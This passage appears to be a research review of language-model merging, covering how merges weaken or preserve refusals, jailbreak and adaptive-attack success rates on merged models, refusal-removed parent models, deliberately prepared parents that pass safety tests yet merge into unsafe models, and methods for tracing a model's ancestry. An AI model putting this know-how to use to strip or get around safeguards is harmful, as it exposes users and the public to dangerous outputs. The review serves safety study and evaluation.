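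The size of the task vectors explains less about plain averaging, which halves both. The averaged merge kept 92% of the refusal parent's score but only 16% of the grading parent's. Half of a large change may still be enough to trigger refusals, and the model doesn't give a grade when it refuses.

The refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal parent's data to 9,000 examples, merging by averaging or TIES still lost the grading ability. DARE with TIES recovered some of it, scoring 20.0% on grading, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The smaller dataset also weakened the refusal parent, so the rerun can't separate the size of the change made by training from how strongly the model learned to refuse. The experiment used only one small model and merged the parents in equal shares. Other proportions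 might have kept both skills.

The two studies fit one rough rule. Suppose there is a direction in the weights that strengthens refusals. Under task arithmetic, a merge moves along it by

movement = sum over parents of λ × (length of the task vector) × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the parent's task vector and that direction. A task vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3, added at a scale of 0.5, moves the model 1.5 units away from refusing. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the longest task vector pointed toward refusing. In Hammoud and colleagues' merges, the specialists' vectors pointed away from it, because moving from the chat model to a specialist undoes some of the chat training.

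Refusals don't depend on one direction only, however. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, compared each of three base models with a public copy from which somebody had removed the refusals, to estimate which weight changes carry them. They then measured how much of a parent's task vector lies in those directions:

overlap = (length of the part inside those directions)² ÷ (length of the whole task vector)².

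A high overlap is a warning sign, but a low overlap doesn't show that a parent model is safe to merge. Fine-tunes for maths and code had an overlap of about 0.001, while a fine-tune with its refusals removed the same way as in the public copy had an overlap of 0.99, partly by construction. But another model, which had lost its refusals through ordinary further training, also had an overlap of 0.001, and merging it into the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to 47%.

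The effect of merging on safety also depends on the base model. Ma and colleagues added a harmless maths fine-tune to three models. Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48% of prompts to between 51% and 65%. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B seemed to become slightly safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of this to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

### How the method changes the result

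In experiments by Ma and colleagues, four merging methods gave harmful-answer rates within 3.5 points of each other. Each merge added only one task vector to a base model, so the methods had no conflicts to resolve. The choice of method can matter a great deal when a merge combines more parent models.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes, with one specialist each for maths, code, following instructions, several languages and safety, then merged all five specialists. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the merges refused when each specialist had trained until its error on held-out examples was lowest.

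| Method | 0.8 billion weights (%) | 2 billion (%) | 4 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

Averaging preserves safeguards poorly because it divides the safety specialist's changes by five, whereas TIES can keep them at full strength. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a concentrated change, which TIES's trimming step protects. The greedy soup selects specialists by accuracy, so it may leave out the safety specialist.

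They also found that training the specialists for longer often helped both TIES and DARE combined with TIES. In models with 4 billion weights, a TIES merge of specialists trained three times as long refused 68.5% of harmful requests. In models with 2 billion weights, the same change cut the TIES merge's refusals from 36.0% to 16.5%. Longer training is therefore not a dependable way to preserve refusals, and even the best of these merges answered nearly a third of the harmful requests.

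### Including safety in the search score

The most direct remedy is to score safety along with ability. Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions and collected the parents' answers. Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and these became the target answers. The search then looked for the merge with the lowest combined loss,

combined loss = safety loss + α × ability loss,

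where each loss measures how poorly the merge predicts the target answers. With α = 0.3, the search raised the Llama 3 merge to 96.0% safe responses, only 1.9 points below Llama 3 itself, while its biology score stayed above both parents'. With α = 1, which gives ability as much weight as safety, the safe-response rate fell to 88.9% and the biology score didn't improve.

The method needed little data. In the Llama 3 merge, 200 examples each for safety and ability worked nearly as well as 1,000. Searching for 200 steps instead of 100 raised safe responses to 97.3% but lowered the biology score from 73.6% to 72.2%.

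The results were weaker with three parents. DARE with TIES reached 81.1%, up from 48.3% without safety examples but still more than 10 points below Mistral. LM-Cocktail improved only from 62.3% to 65.3%. The method also needs at least one parent with reliable refusals, to supply the refusals that the search learns to preserve. Hammoud and colleagues add that all the parents must share an architecture and a chat format.

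### Merging a fine-tune back with its original

Merging a fine-tune with its original chat model can restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, without any safety data.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B for four tasks, three times each, and averaged each fine-tuned model with the original. They chose the mixing proportions based on task performance. The table shows the share of 330 harmful instructions that each model followed.

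| Task | Original model (%) | Fine-tune (%) | Fine-tune averaged with the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.22 | 14.80 | 6.38 |
| Medical assistance | 1.22 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Writing code | 1.22 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Using software tools | 1.22 | 3.45 | 2.44 |

The merged models did at least as well on their tasks as the fine-tunes, with the best results when the fine-tune's share was around 50% to 60%. In these cases the damage to refusals shrank much faster than the new skill did, which makes the method useful. It works only if the original model refuses reliably.

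SLERP and DARE did much worse on the medical task, with their merges following 24.3% and 23.4% of the harmful instructions. The SLERP result is puzzling because SLERP and averaging give nearly the same weights when the models are closely related. Farn and colleagues chose the merging proportions separately for each method, which could explain some of the gap. But they also report that harmful answers rose faster with SLERP as the fine-tune's share increased.

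Gemma 2B showed a smaller improvement, from 7.0% to 4.6%. The evidence covers only models with 2 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on harmless data. If someone deliberately fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests, half of the change might be enough to keep the harmful behaviour.

### Checking one layer at a time

Merging the whole model back gives up some of the fine-tuning everywhere. *SafeMERGE* describes a way to change only the layers that seem to have drifted. It compares a safety-trained model with its untrained base to find each layer's safety change, V. It then projects the layer's fine-tuning change, ΔW, onto that change and measures the angle between the two:

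C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, and ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).

If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method mixes that layer with the matching layer of a separate model trained on safe responses.

Suppose a layer has only two weights and its safety change is (2, 0). C then doubles the first number and sets the second to zero. A fine-tuning change of (4, 3) becomes (8, 0), which gives ρ = 0.8, so the layer stays as it is at a threshold of 0.7. A change of (3, 4) becomes (6, 0), which gives ρ = 0.6, so the layer needs repair. If the safe model's change is (5, 0) and the fine-tuned model has a 70% share in the merge, the repaired change is 0.7 × (3, 4) + 0.3 × (5, 0) = (3.6, 2.8).

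After fine-tuning on maths problems, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the prompts in one test, up from 11.3%. A repair method cut this to 8.8% without lowering the maths score. The experiments covered four models and two main tasks, and in six of the eight combinations the repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model. The method changed about 30 layers in each model.

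A version of the test that used the size of the change instead of its direction did much worse. With that version, the Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 17.4% of prompts, and its maths score fell from 78.2% to 42.1%. Large changes often carry the new skill, so removing them damages it.

However, the test can detect changes that go off to the side of the safety training but not those that directly undo it, because ρ as defined can never be negative. For example, a change of (−5, 0), which reverses the safety training, becomes (−10, 0) and gets a perfect score of 1. This limitation may matter little after ordinary training on maths or medical data, where the method did well.

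Ma and colleagues tried a remedy that covers this case, SubSafe-Merge, which removes the part of a task vector that overlaps with the refusal directions and adds the rest. When they merged a refusal-removed model into Qwen2.5 7B, SubSafe-Merge cut harmful answers from 46% to 18%, about the original model's level, without changing the maths score. It barely helped with a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary training, and that merge still gave harmful answers to 45% of prompts. A variant of SafeMERGE that discards the overlapping layers matched SubSafe-Merge on the refusal-removed model.

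### Limiting movement in sensitive directions

AlignMerge builds the safeguard into the merging formula. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, look for the change from a chat model, δ, that minimises the sum of three penalties:

- the distance between δ and the parents' task vectors
- movement along the directions that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts
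- any shortfall below a minimum safety score, such as 95% of the chat model's score

The first two penalties work against each other. Suppose the parents' average change along a sensitive direction is −1, and the second penalty counts four times as heavily as the first. The method minimises (δ + 1)² + 4δ², which gives δ = −0.2, so the merge keeps only a fifth of that change. Along a direction that doesn't affect safety, the second penalty is zero and the merge keeps the whole change.

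Roy and colleagues merged the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model and specialists whose toxic-output rates were 25.8% and 24.1%. The safety-trained parent's rate was 6.1%. The merged model's rate was 22.7% with plain averaging, 17.6% with TIES, 11.8% with SafeMERGE, 10.5% with the safety-scored search of Hammoud and colleagues, and 8.3% with AlignMerge. The AlignMerge model's general ability was almost the same as the best specialist's.

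The developers made these comparisons themselves. AlignMerge also guides its merging with an index of how clearly the model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. A high score on that index is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the toxicity rates are more informative. If the index misses some kind of harmful behaviour, the penalties may not protect against it. Song and Zheng describe another method, LED-Merging, which locates the neurons most important for safety and for each skill, then keeps conflicting changes to them apart.

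### Balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers also use merging to balance several goals of safety training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. The first is to train a single model on a mixture of data for all three goals, and the second is to train five models on different parts of the data and merge them.

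The paper's own subspace merging method, RESM, gives more influence to unusually large changes and adjusts how many patterns it keeps in each layer. On Llama 3 8B, it improved the average of the three goals by 14.97% over the original chat model, compared with 10.16% for the best data mixture. On Mistral 7B, the gains were 3.36% and 1.53%. Plain averaging, another merging method, did worse than the best data mixture on both models, gaining 7.39% on Llama 3 and 0.04% on Mistral.

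The large gain on Llama 3 came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The harmlessness score averages a test of safe behaviour and a test of how well a model avoids refusing harmless requests. RESM raised the refusal score from 27.0 to 69.3, but the safe behaviour score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. On Mistral, both scores rose by about six points, but honesty fell slightly.

### What refusal tests miss

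A fixed list of harmful prompts shows only how a model responds to those wordings, but a determined user can reword a request many times. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested their merges with adaptive attacks, which search automatically for a wording that gets a harmful answer.

Merges that looked similarly safe on the fixed list of prompts behaved very differently under attack. With a maths fine-tune merged in at a scale of 0.6, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 10% of 50 fixed prompts and 28% of the attacked versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 6% and 12%. When Ma and colleagues tried a set of public jailbreak templates, they succeeded on 66% to 76% of prompts for the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% for the Llama merges. With only 50 prompts, the individual rates are imprecise, but Qwen was more vulnerable than Llama under every attack they tried.

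The clearest mismatch came from Gemma 2 9B. Its maths merge gave harmful answers to only 2% of fixed prompts, the lowest for any of the six base models tested, but to 60% with the templates. The unmerged Gemma was about as vulnerable to the templates, at 64%, so the merge inherited the weakness. A merged model can be unsafe because of a parent rather than the merging, and a good score on fixed prompts can hide the parent's weakness.

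The classifiers add another source of error. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed, a rule that matched human judgement on 84 of 100 sampled answers. Llama Guard 3 alone flagged 10 to 40 percentage points more answers as harmful. Hammoud and colleagues used only an earlier version of Llama Guard. Their comparisons between merges are therefore more reliable than their exact rates, and rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

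Refusal tests can also make a damaged model look safe. A merge that has become incoherent gives few useful answers to harmful requests, and one that refuses nearly everything scores perfectly. Testers therefore also need to measure the merged model's ability and how often it refuses harmless requests. Choudhary and colleagues measured the latter. Song and Zheng recommend checking safeguards at different levels of ability, because a merge may be safe at one level and less safe at another.

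A merge needs its own safety tests even if all its parents passed theirs, mainly because people can deliberately prepare parent models that pass safety tests individually but produce an unsafe model when merged. Several studies cited by Ma and colleagues examine this threat. Roy and colleagues also describe the merges by Hammoud and colleagues as unsafe even when every parent was safe, but each of those merges had a parent that gave safe responses to 65% of prompts or fewer.

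## How common are merged models, and can their ancestry be traced?

Merged models seem to be a small minority of shared open-weight models, but nobody can count them exactly because the public record contains only what uploaders choose to declare. Researchers can recover some of the missing ancestry from the models themselves. For merges, this has worked best when they could compare a merge's weights with those of its possible parents.

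### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) put the number at 2.9 million in July.

People who upload a model can name its parent or parents and say whether they made it by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or adding an adapter. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. An adapter is a small set of extra weights used alongside the parent's own. The site uses these declarations to draw a family tree for each base model.

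Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a model's parent, and it doesn't check what they enter. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models have one listed. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the rest are variants whose origin isn't recorded.

Missing entries make merges harder to trace than fine-tunes. Suppose 80% of models have a correct entry. Tracing a fine-tune back three generations takes three correct entries, and the chance of having all three is 0.8³, or 51%. If the model is a merge of two merges, each of which also came from two merges, tracing it back three generations takes seven correct entries (for the model, its two parents and its four grandparents). The chance falls to 0.8⁷, or 21%.

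### How many models are merges

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and found that merges were considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies.

An atlas of models by Horwitz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common merged models are. It links each model to its declared parents, and a model can have several. The part they describe has about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, there could be no more than 62,972 links, so at least 2,000 or so extra links must come from models with more than one declared parent. If each extra link belonged to a merge of two models, merges would make up about 3% of this part of the atlas.

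That estimate could be off in either direction. Merges with many parents would lower it, and groups that contain several base models would raise it. The atlas also covers only models with documented relatives, so the share among all uploads may be quite different.

Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among image models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. The researchers caution that merging may not have caused the difference, because people may prefer to merge models that are already good or popular.

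*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of derivation. A merge of two fine-tunes has been through two rounds, fine-tuning and then merging. If the study counted such merges this way, they received less than 7% of downloads, because that figure also includes fine-tunes of fine-tunes.

The number of models advertised as having their safeguards removed is even less certain. Uploaders usually mention this in a model's name, description or free-form tags, so a search would miss any model whose uploader used other words or didn't mention it. Hitit and colleagues merged 48 fine-tunes, at least five of which had such a label, but that selection is too small to represent the whole site.

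### Deep families and a possible single network

Most families are wide and shallow. In the atlas, 79% of models are childless and have at least one childless sibling. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, and the family covered five generations. Five of its 18 children were fine-tunes and the other 13 were quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

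A few lineages are much longer, and Laufer and colleagues found some with nearly 40 generations. A developer assessing a base model's risks can't test such distant descendants because they don't exist yet.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. Random links can cause this quite suddenly. For example, if there are 1,000 separate families and each merge joins two at random, 400 merges still leave many small clusters. Once there are more than 500 merges, the average family has more than one link and a single large cluster begins to form. After 1,000 merges, that cluster contains about 80% of the families.

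The prediction is doubtful because real merges aren't random. Ordinary weight merging works mainly between models with the same base, so most merges add links within a family rather than between families. Exceptions include stacking layers from different models and merging fine-tunes of closely related releases, such as two versions of Mistral 7B, if the site lists those versions as separate bases. Models with no declared relatives would stay outside the network. Merging could plausibly join many families of similar language models, but it is unlikely to connect nearly everything on the site.

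### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions of parent models and their children, and found that the licence changed in about 48,000 of 320,065 parent-child links (14.98%).

Most of these changes were towards looser terms. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. The licences at the start mostly restrict use, such as Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences, and those at the end are more open. The Gemma licence forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither condition. Relabelling a model doesn't necessarily cancel its parent's terms, and a merge may have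 to meet the terms of several parents.

The 84% figure makes the trend look somewhat stronger than it is. Even random changes would fit the best possible order more than half the time, because the order is chosen to suit them. The end of the order also includes copyleft licences such as GPL 3.0, which are more open than the Gemma licence but let people share and change a work only if they keep its terms.

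On average, a child's *model card*, the page that describes its training, uses and risks, was also about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards that contained the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This wording appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, probably because the software for making them writes a card by default. It did not appear in the cards of merges or quantized copies.

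These averages partly reflect a few very popular models. If the average child's card is half as long as its parent's, and 5,000 characters shorter, then the parents' cards average about 10,000 characters, nearly three times the average for all cards on the site. A base model probably counts once for each child, so well-documented models with thousands of children would dominate the comparison.

Estimates of how many models have a card also differ. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues report that more than 60% have none. Their data come from different dates, and they may have treated empty or very short cards differently.

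Child models also tend to have fewer languages listed than their parents, and the languages kept or added are mostly English. The declared task, such as generating text or classifying images, changed between parent and child in 23% of links.

Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models were more alike than parents and children. This can happen if siblings change in the same way. For example, if a parent lists eight languages and two of its fine-tunes list only English, the fine-tunes match each other better than they match the parent. If every child instead changed a random tenth of its parent's labels, the reverse would be true.

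This analysis covers the text describing the models, not their weights or behaviour, so it can't show whether abilities or refusals follow the same pattern. It also covers only fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues left out merges because a model with two parents doesn't fit into a tree.

### Comparing what models write

Disputes over a model's origin show why declarations aren't enough. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported in July 2025 that the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B matched unusually closely. On the group's measure, the correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

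Some methods infer ancestry only from what models write, so they also work on models that a company offers through a website. An early example comes from Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, who adapted a measure of genetic distance between populations. They cut off lines of maths or code partway through, had each model continue them many times, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

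S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all lines. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose the two models are compared on one unfinished line. Model 1 continues it with "four" 80% of the time and "five" 20% of the time, while model 2 uses "four" 60% of the time and "five" 40% of the time. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and the bottom is 0.59, so S is 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. Two models that never gave the same continuation would have a similarity of zero.

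Yax and colleagues compared 111 open and 45 closed models, and most grouped into their known families. The method also reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral fine-tunes whose history was public. When it used code instead of maths, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

PhyloLM can't represent a merge. It builds a tree with every model at the tip of its own branch, following the usual assumption in biology that common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B still exists alongside its descendants, but the tree shows it as their relative, not their ancestor. A merge also gets a single branch, placed according to its average behaviour. Yax and colleagues left merging to later research.

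Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared the meaning of whole answers. They gave 600 questions to each of 305 models, used another model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compressed the result to 128 numbers per model. PhyloLM would treat "holiday" and "vacation" as different because they start with different letters, but this method gives them similar numbers because they have similar meanings.

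Wu and colleagues tested the method on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. With the best version of LLM DNA, the classifier labeled 93% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% with PhyloLM. The classifier also ranked a related pair above a random pair about 99% of the time with LLM DNA, compared with 79% with PhyloLM.

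The test was fairly easy, because most random pairs come from different families. Models that split text into the same word fragments tend to be more alike, and accuracy fell to 87% when Wu and colleagues used only those models. The study also lists pairs that the classifier wrongly called related as examples of undocumented relationships. One is Falcon 7B and a Qwen coding model, but these come from different developers, and the match looks more like a mistake. Other listed pairs, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, share a developer and may behave alike because of similar training data, even if neither model's weights came from the other.

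LLM DNA measures how far apart two models are but not which came first. A merge could therefore count as related to each of its parents in a pairwise test, but the family tree that Wu and colleagues built from the distances can put it in only one place. The experiments don't test whether the method can identify a merge's parents. Distance is also a poor guide to how many steps separate two models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ten maths problems moved it 0.69 units, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80.

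### Working out who is the parent

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to determine the direction of descent too. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to the correct answers in its training data, and later descendants partly keep this gain. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, measures how much better or worse one model is than another on each task, then scores the first model as a possible parent:

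score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, largest loss).

A true parent should differ from its child only on the task the child was last trained on. For example, if someone fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation, the maths model should differ from its child only on translation.

| Possible parent → child | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
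|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model → translation model | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base model → translation model | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| Translation model → maths model | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The maths model has the highest score, so it is the most likely parent of the translation model. TRACE-Edge calculates this score for every pair of models and chooses the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees of seven or nine models each and measured how often each method found a model's true parent. They also tried a variant, TRACE-Set, that infers which tasks each model's lineage was trained on and matches them up.

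| Method | Tested with the training examples (%) | Tested with new examples of the same tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every model a child of the base | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7 | 50.0 |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0 | 55.8 |

Somebody who downloads a stranger's model rarely has its training examples, so the second column is more realistic. Even there, the method was given the identity of the base model, all the possible training tasks and every member of the family, which an investigator often wouldn't have.

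Ogawa and colleagues excluded merges from the study, and the scoring rule suggests why merges would cause problems. Suppose someone averages the maths model with a summarisation model that has the same base, and the merge keeps half of each skill. Compared with the maths parent, the merge is 0.4 worse at maths and 0.3 better at summarising, so it scores −0.1. Compared with the base model, it is 0.4 better at maths and 0.3 better at summarising, so it scores 0.1. TRACE-Edge would rank the base model above the maths parent, although the merge came directly from the maths parent.

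### Comparing weights

Weights give clearer evidence of a model's ancestry. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every parent-child link in their trees from the distances between models' weights, but the distances did not show which model was the parent. Weights can also reveal several parents, because a merged model contains a share of each parent's weights.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) includes a small test with image models. The experiment merged each pair of three pretrained models by averaging, then made five fine-tunes of each original and each merge. Comparing the merged models' weights with the average weights of each original's fine-tunes identified both parents every time. However, with only three possible pairs, guessing would have been right a third of the time.

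*Witness Overlap* (2026) tests whether a merge descends from its family's base model or the other way round, using other members of the family for comparison. With only one of them, the method got the direction right about 96% to 97% of the time for TIES and SLERP merges of two fine-tunes. It doesn't identify which fine-tunes went into the merge.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can identify a merged model's parents and the proportions in which they were mixed, as long as the parents are among the candidate models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model's files, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes of a typical model with seven billion weights. The positions are the same for every model of the same shape, so the weights sampled from a merge combine the parents' sampled weights in the same proportions as the full model does.

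The toy models used earlier to explain merging methods show how this works. The task vectors of A and B are (0.4, 0, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.5, 0). The equal average of A and B differs from the base by (0.3, −0.05, 0.1, 0.05). Only A changed the fourth weight, by 0.1, and the merge changed it by 0.05, so A's share is 0.5. Only B changed the second weight, by −0.1, and the merge changed it by −0.05, so B's share is also 0.5. These shares also give the right values for the other two weights. With real models, the tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled numbers.

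Subtracting the base model's weights is essential because two fine-tunes of the same base have almost the same weights, so a calculation on the full weights can barely distinguish them. Their task vectors, the differences that remain after subtraction, usually point in quite different directions, which makes each model's share of the merge much easier to separate.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the tool against merges with published mergekit recipes. For a SLERP merge whose proportions varied from layer to layer, the proportions the tool recovered had a correlation of 0.999 with the real ones. For a merge that used DARE with TIES, the recovered shares were within 0.011 of those in the recipe. These results are impressive, but the tool's developers ran the tests themselves, on only a handful of merges.

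They also tested whether the tool could find the base model of 15 ordinary public models. It identified the right one in all 13 cases where the base was among the candidates and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%, which would matter in a scan of millions of models.

Developers often continue training a model after merging, which makes the merge harder to recognise. The tool measures how much better a mixture of parents explains a model than the best single parent does. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. A fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can score about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant parent improves the fit slightly by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require a score of at least 0.30 before they call a model a merge, which is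 only slightly below the score of a fine-tuned merge.

The tool's reference collection contains 37 base models, so an investigator has to add any fine-tunes that might be parents. Horwitz and colleagues counted about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family alone. Sampling all of them would mean reading 2 to 5 terabytes of data, assuming they were all full-sized. This is feasible for a company or a hosting site but inconvenient for one user, and it would miss any parent that somebody has deleted or never published.

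ModelDNA rejects models made by stacking layers, and it can't separate the shares of two parents whose task vectors are nearly the same. It also can't detect distillation, which copies no weights. Comparing outputs may not reveal distillation either, since Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's answers still landed near other Qwen models in the LLM DNA study.

Someone who wants to hide a merge's parents can also change its weights without changing its answers, for example by reordering its neurons. Some of modelDNA's measures still work after this, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat a mismatch between these and the direct comparison as a warning sign. But to recover the proportions, the tool must match each sampled weight with the same position in the parents, so this step would fail unless someone first put the neurons back in order.

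## How closely does merging resemble recombination in living things?

Like biological recombination, merging combines useful changes that arose in separate lineages, and it works best between relatives. The two processes differ in how offspring inherit those changes and in who or what selects the offspring to keep. The comparison is therefore useful for predicting some results of merging but not others.

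### What recombination does

Recombination gives offspring a new mix of their parents' DNA. *The maintenance of sex* describes two advantages of sexual reproduction that the geneticist Ronald Fisher identified.

The Fisher-Muller argument, which Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller reached independently, holds that recombination speeds adaptation by bringing useful mutations together. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different bacteria, and each would take 200 generations to spread through the population. If the bacteria only copy themselves, their descendants compete and one line dies out. Its mutation then has to arise again in the surviving line, so the population needs about 400 generations to acquire both. If the bacteria can recombine, one descendant can inherit both mutations, which then spread together in little more than 200 generations. The advantage depends on large populations,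 high mutation rates and mutations with small effects. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* reports support for the argument from an experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*.

Recombination also separates good changes from harmful ones. Suppose a mutation that speeds growth by 5% arises in a cell with a defect that slows growth by 7%. The cell's descendants grow about 2% more slowly than the rest of the population, so the good mutation dies out with them. Recombination lets some offspring inherit the improvement without the defect. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared yeast populations with and without the ability to reproduce sexually, over 300 generations of ordinary cell division and 11 rounds of sex. They attributed the advantage of sex to this separation of good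 mutations from harmful ones.

### Hybrids that spread and hybrids that fail

A hybrid is the offspring of parents from different species or from populations that have long been apart. The Africanized honeybee is a well-known example. In 1957, swarms of an African subspecies escaped from a breeding experiment in Brazil, then interbred with the European honeybees already there and outcompeted them. The hybrids advanced 300 to 500 kilometres a year and covered much of the Americas in less than 50 years (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020, *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*). They defend their nests more aggressively than European bees, and attempts to slow their spread mostly failed.

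Climate seems to have stopped the spread of bees with African ancestry. Calfee and colleagues sequenced the DNA of more than 300 bees and found that African ancestry gives way to European ancestry at almost the same latitude in North and South America, about 32.7° north in California and 32.3° south in Argentina. The bees that went north had travelled more than five times as far as those that went south. The hybrids survive cold winters poorly.

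It isn't clear how much of the bees' success came from hybridization. The hybrids in Brazil have about 84% African ancestry, and their advantage in warm regions seems to come largely from African genes. Some European genes have become unusually common there, which suggests they helped too.

Ellstrand and Schierenbeck (2000), in *Hybridization as a Stimulus for the Evolution of Invasiveness in Plants?*, proposed that hybridization can help a plant become invasive, meaning able to colonise new places. They collected 28 cases from 12 plant families in which an invasive line arose after a spontaneous cross. In one, sugar beet grown for seed near the Mediterranean crossed with wild beet. The hybrids look like the crop, but they flower in their first year and leave a woody root that damages harvesting machinery.

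Ellstrand and Schierenbeck suggested four ways in which a cross might produce an invader:

- It can combine traits in a new way.
- It can give selection more genetic variation to work on.
- It can produce unusually vigorous hybrids, whose vigour lasts if they reproduce without further mixing.
- It can free the offspring from harmful mutations that built up in small, isolated populations.

The list of invasive hybrids came from a search for the most convincing cases, so it shows that hybrids can become invasive but not how often they do. Only a small fraction of crosses were expected to produce fitter offspring. The best crosses should be between parents at an intermediate genetic distance, because close relatives add little to each other and distant ones may have sterile or weak offspring.

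Other evidence is mixed. *Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success* reports a case that fits the hypothesis. *Plant Invasion Research in Russia* describes a cross between a native European plant and an invasive American one, in which the hybrid competes less well than its American parent. In *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks*, interbreeding between two invading populations of a beetle had no overall effect on fitness.

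### What merging has in common with recombination

Laufer and colleagues describe merging as "a form of sexual reproduction with two or more parents". The Fisher-Muller argument, that recombination can bring together beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals, carries over fairly directly. One team can fine-tune a model for maths while another fine-tunes the same base for Japanese, and a merge can combine the two sets of changes without either team repeating the other's training.

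*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 preprint by the biologist Giorgio Gilestro, tests this with three specialist models, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The merged models answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With a larger base model, the scores were 87% and 81%. The results need independent confirmation because they come from small models and three to five training runs each, and because AI models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under Gilestro's direction.

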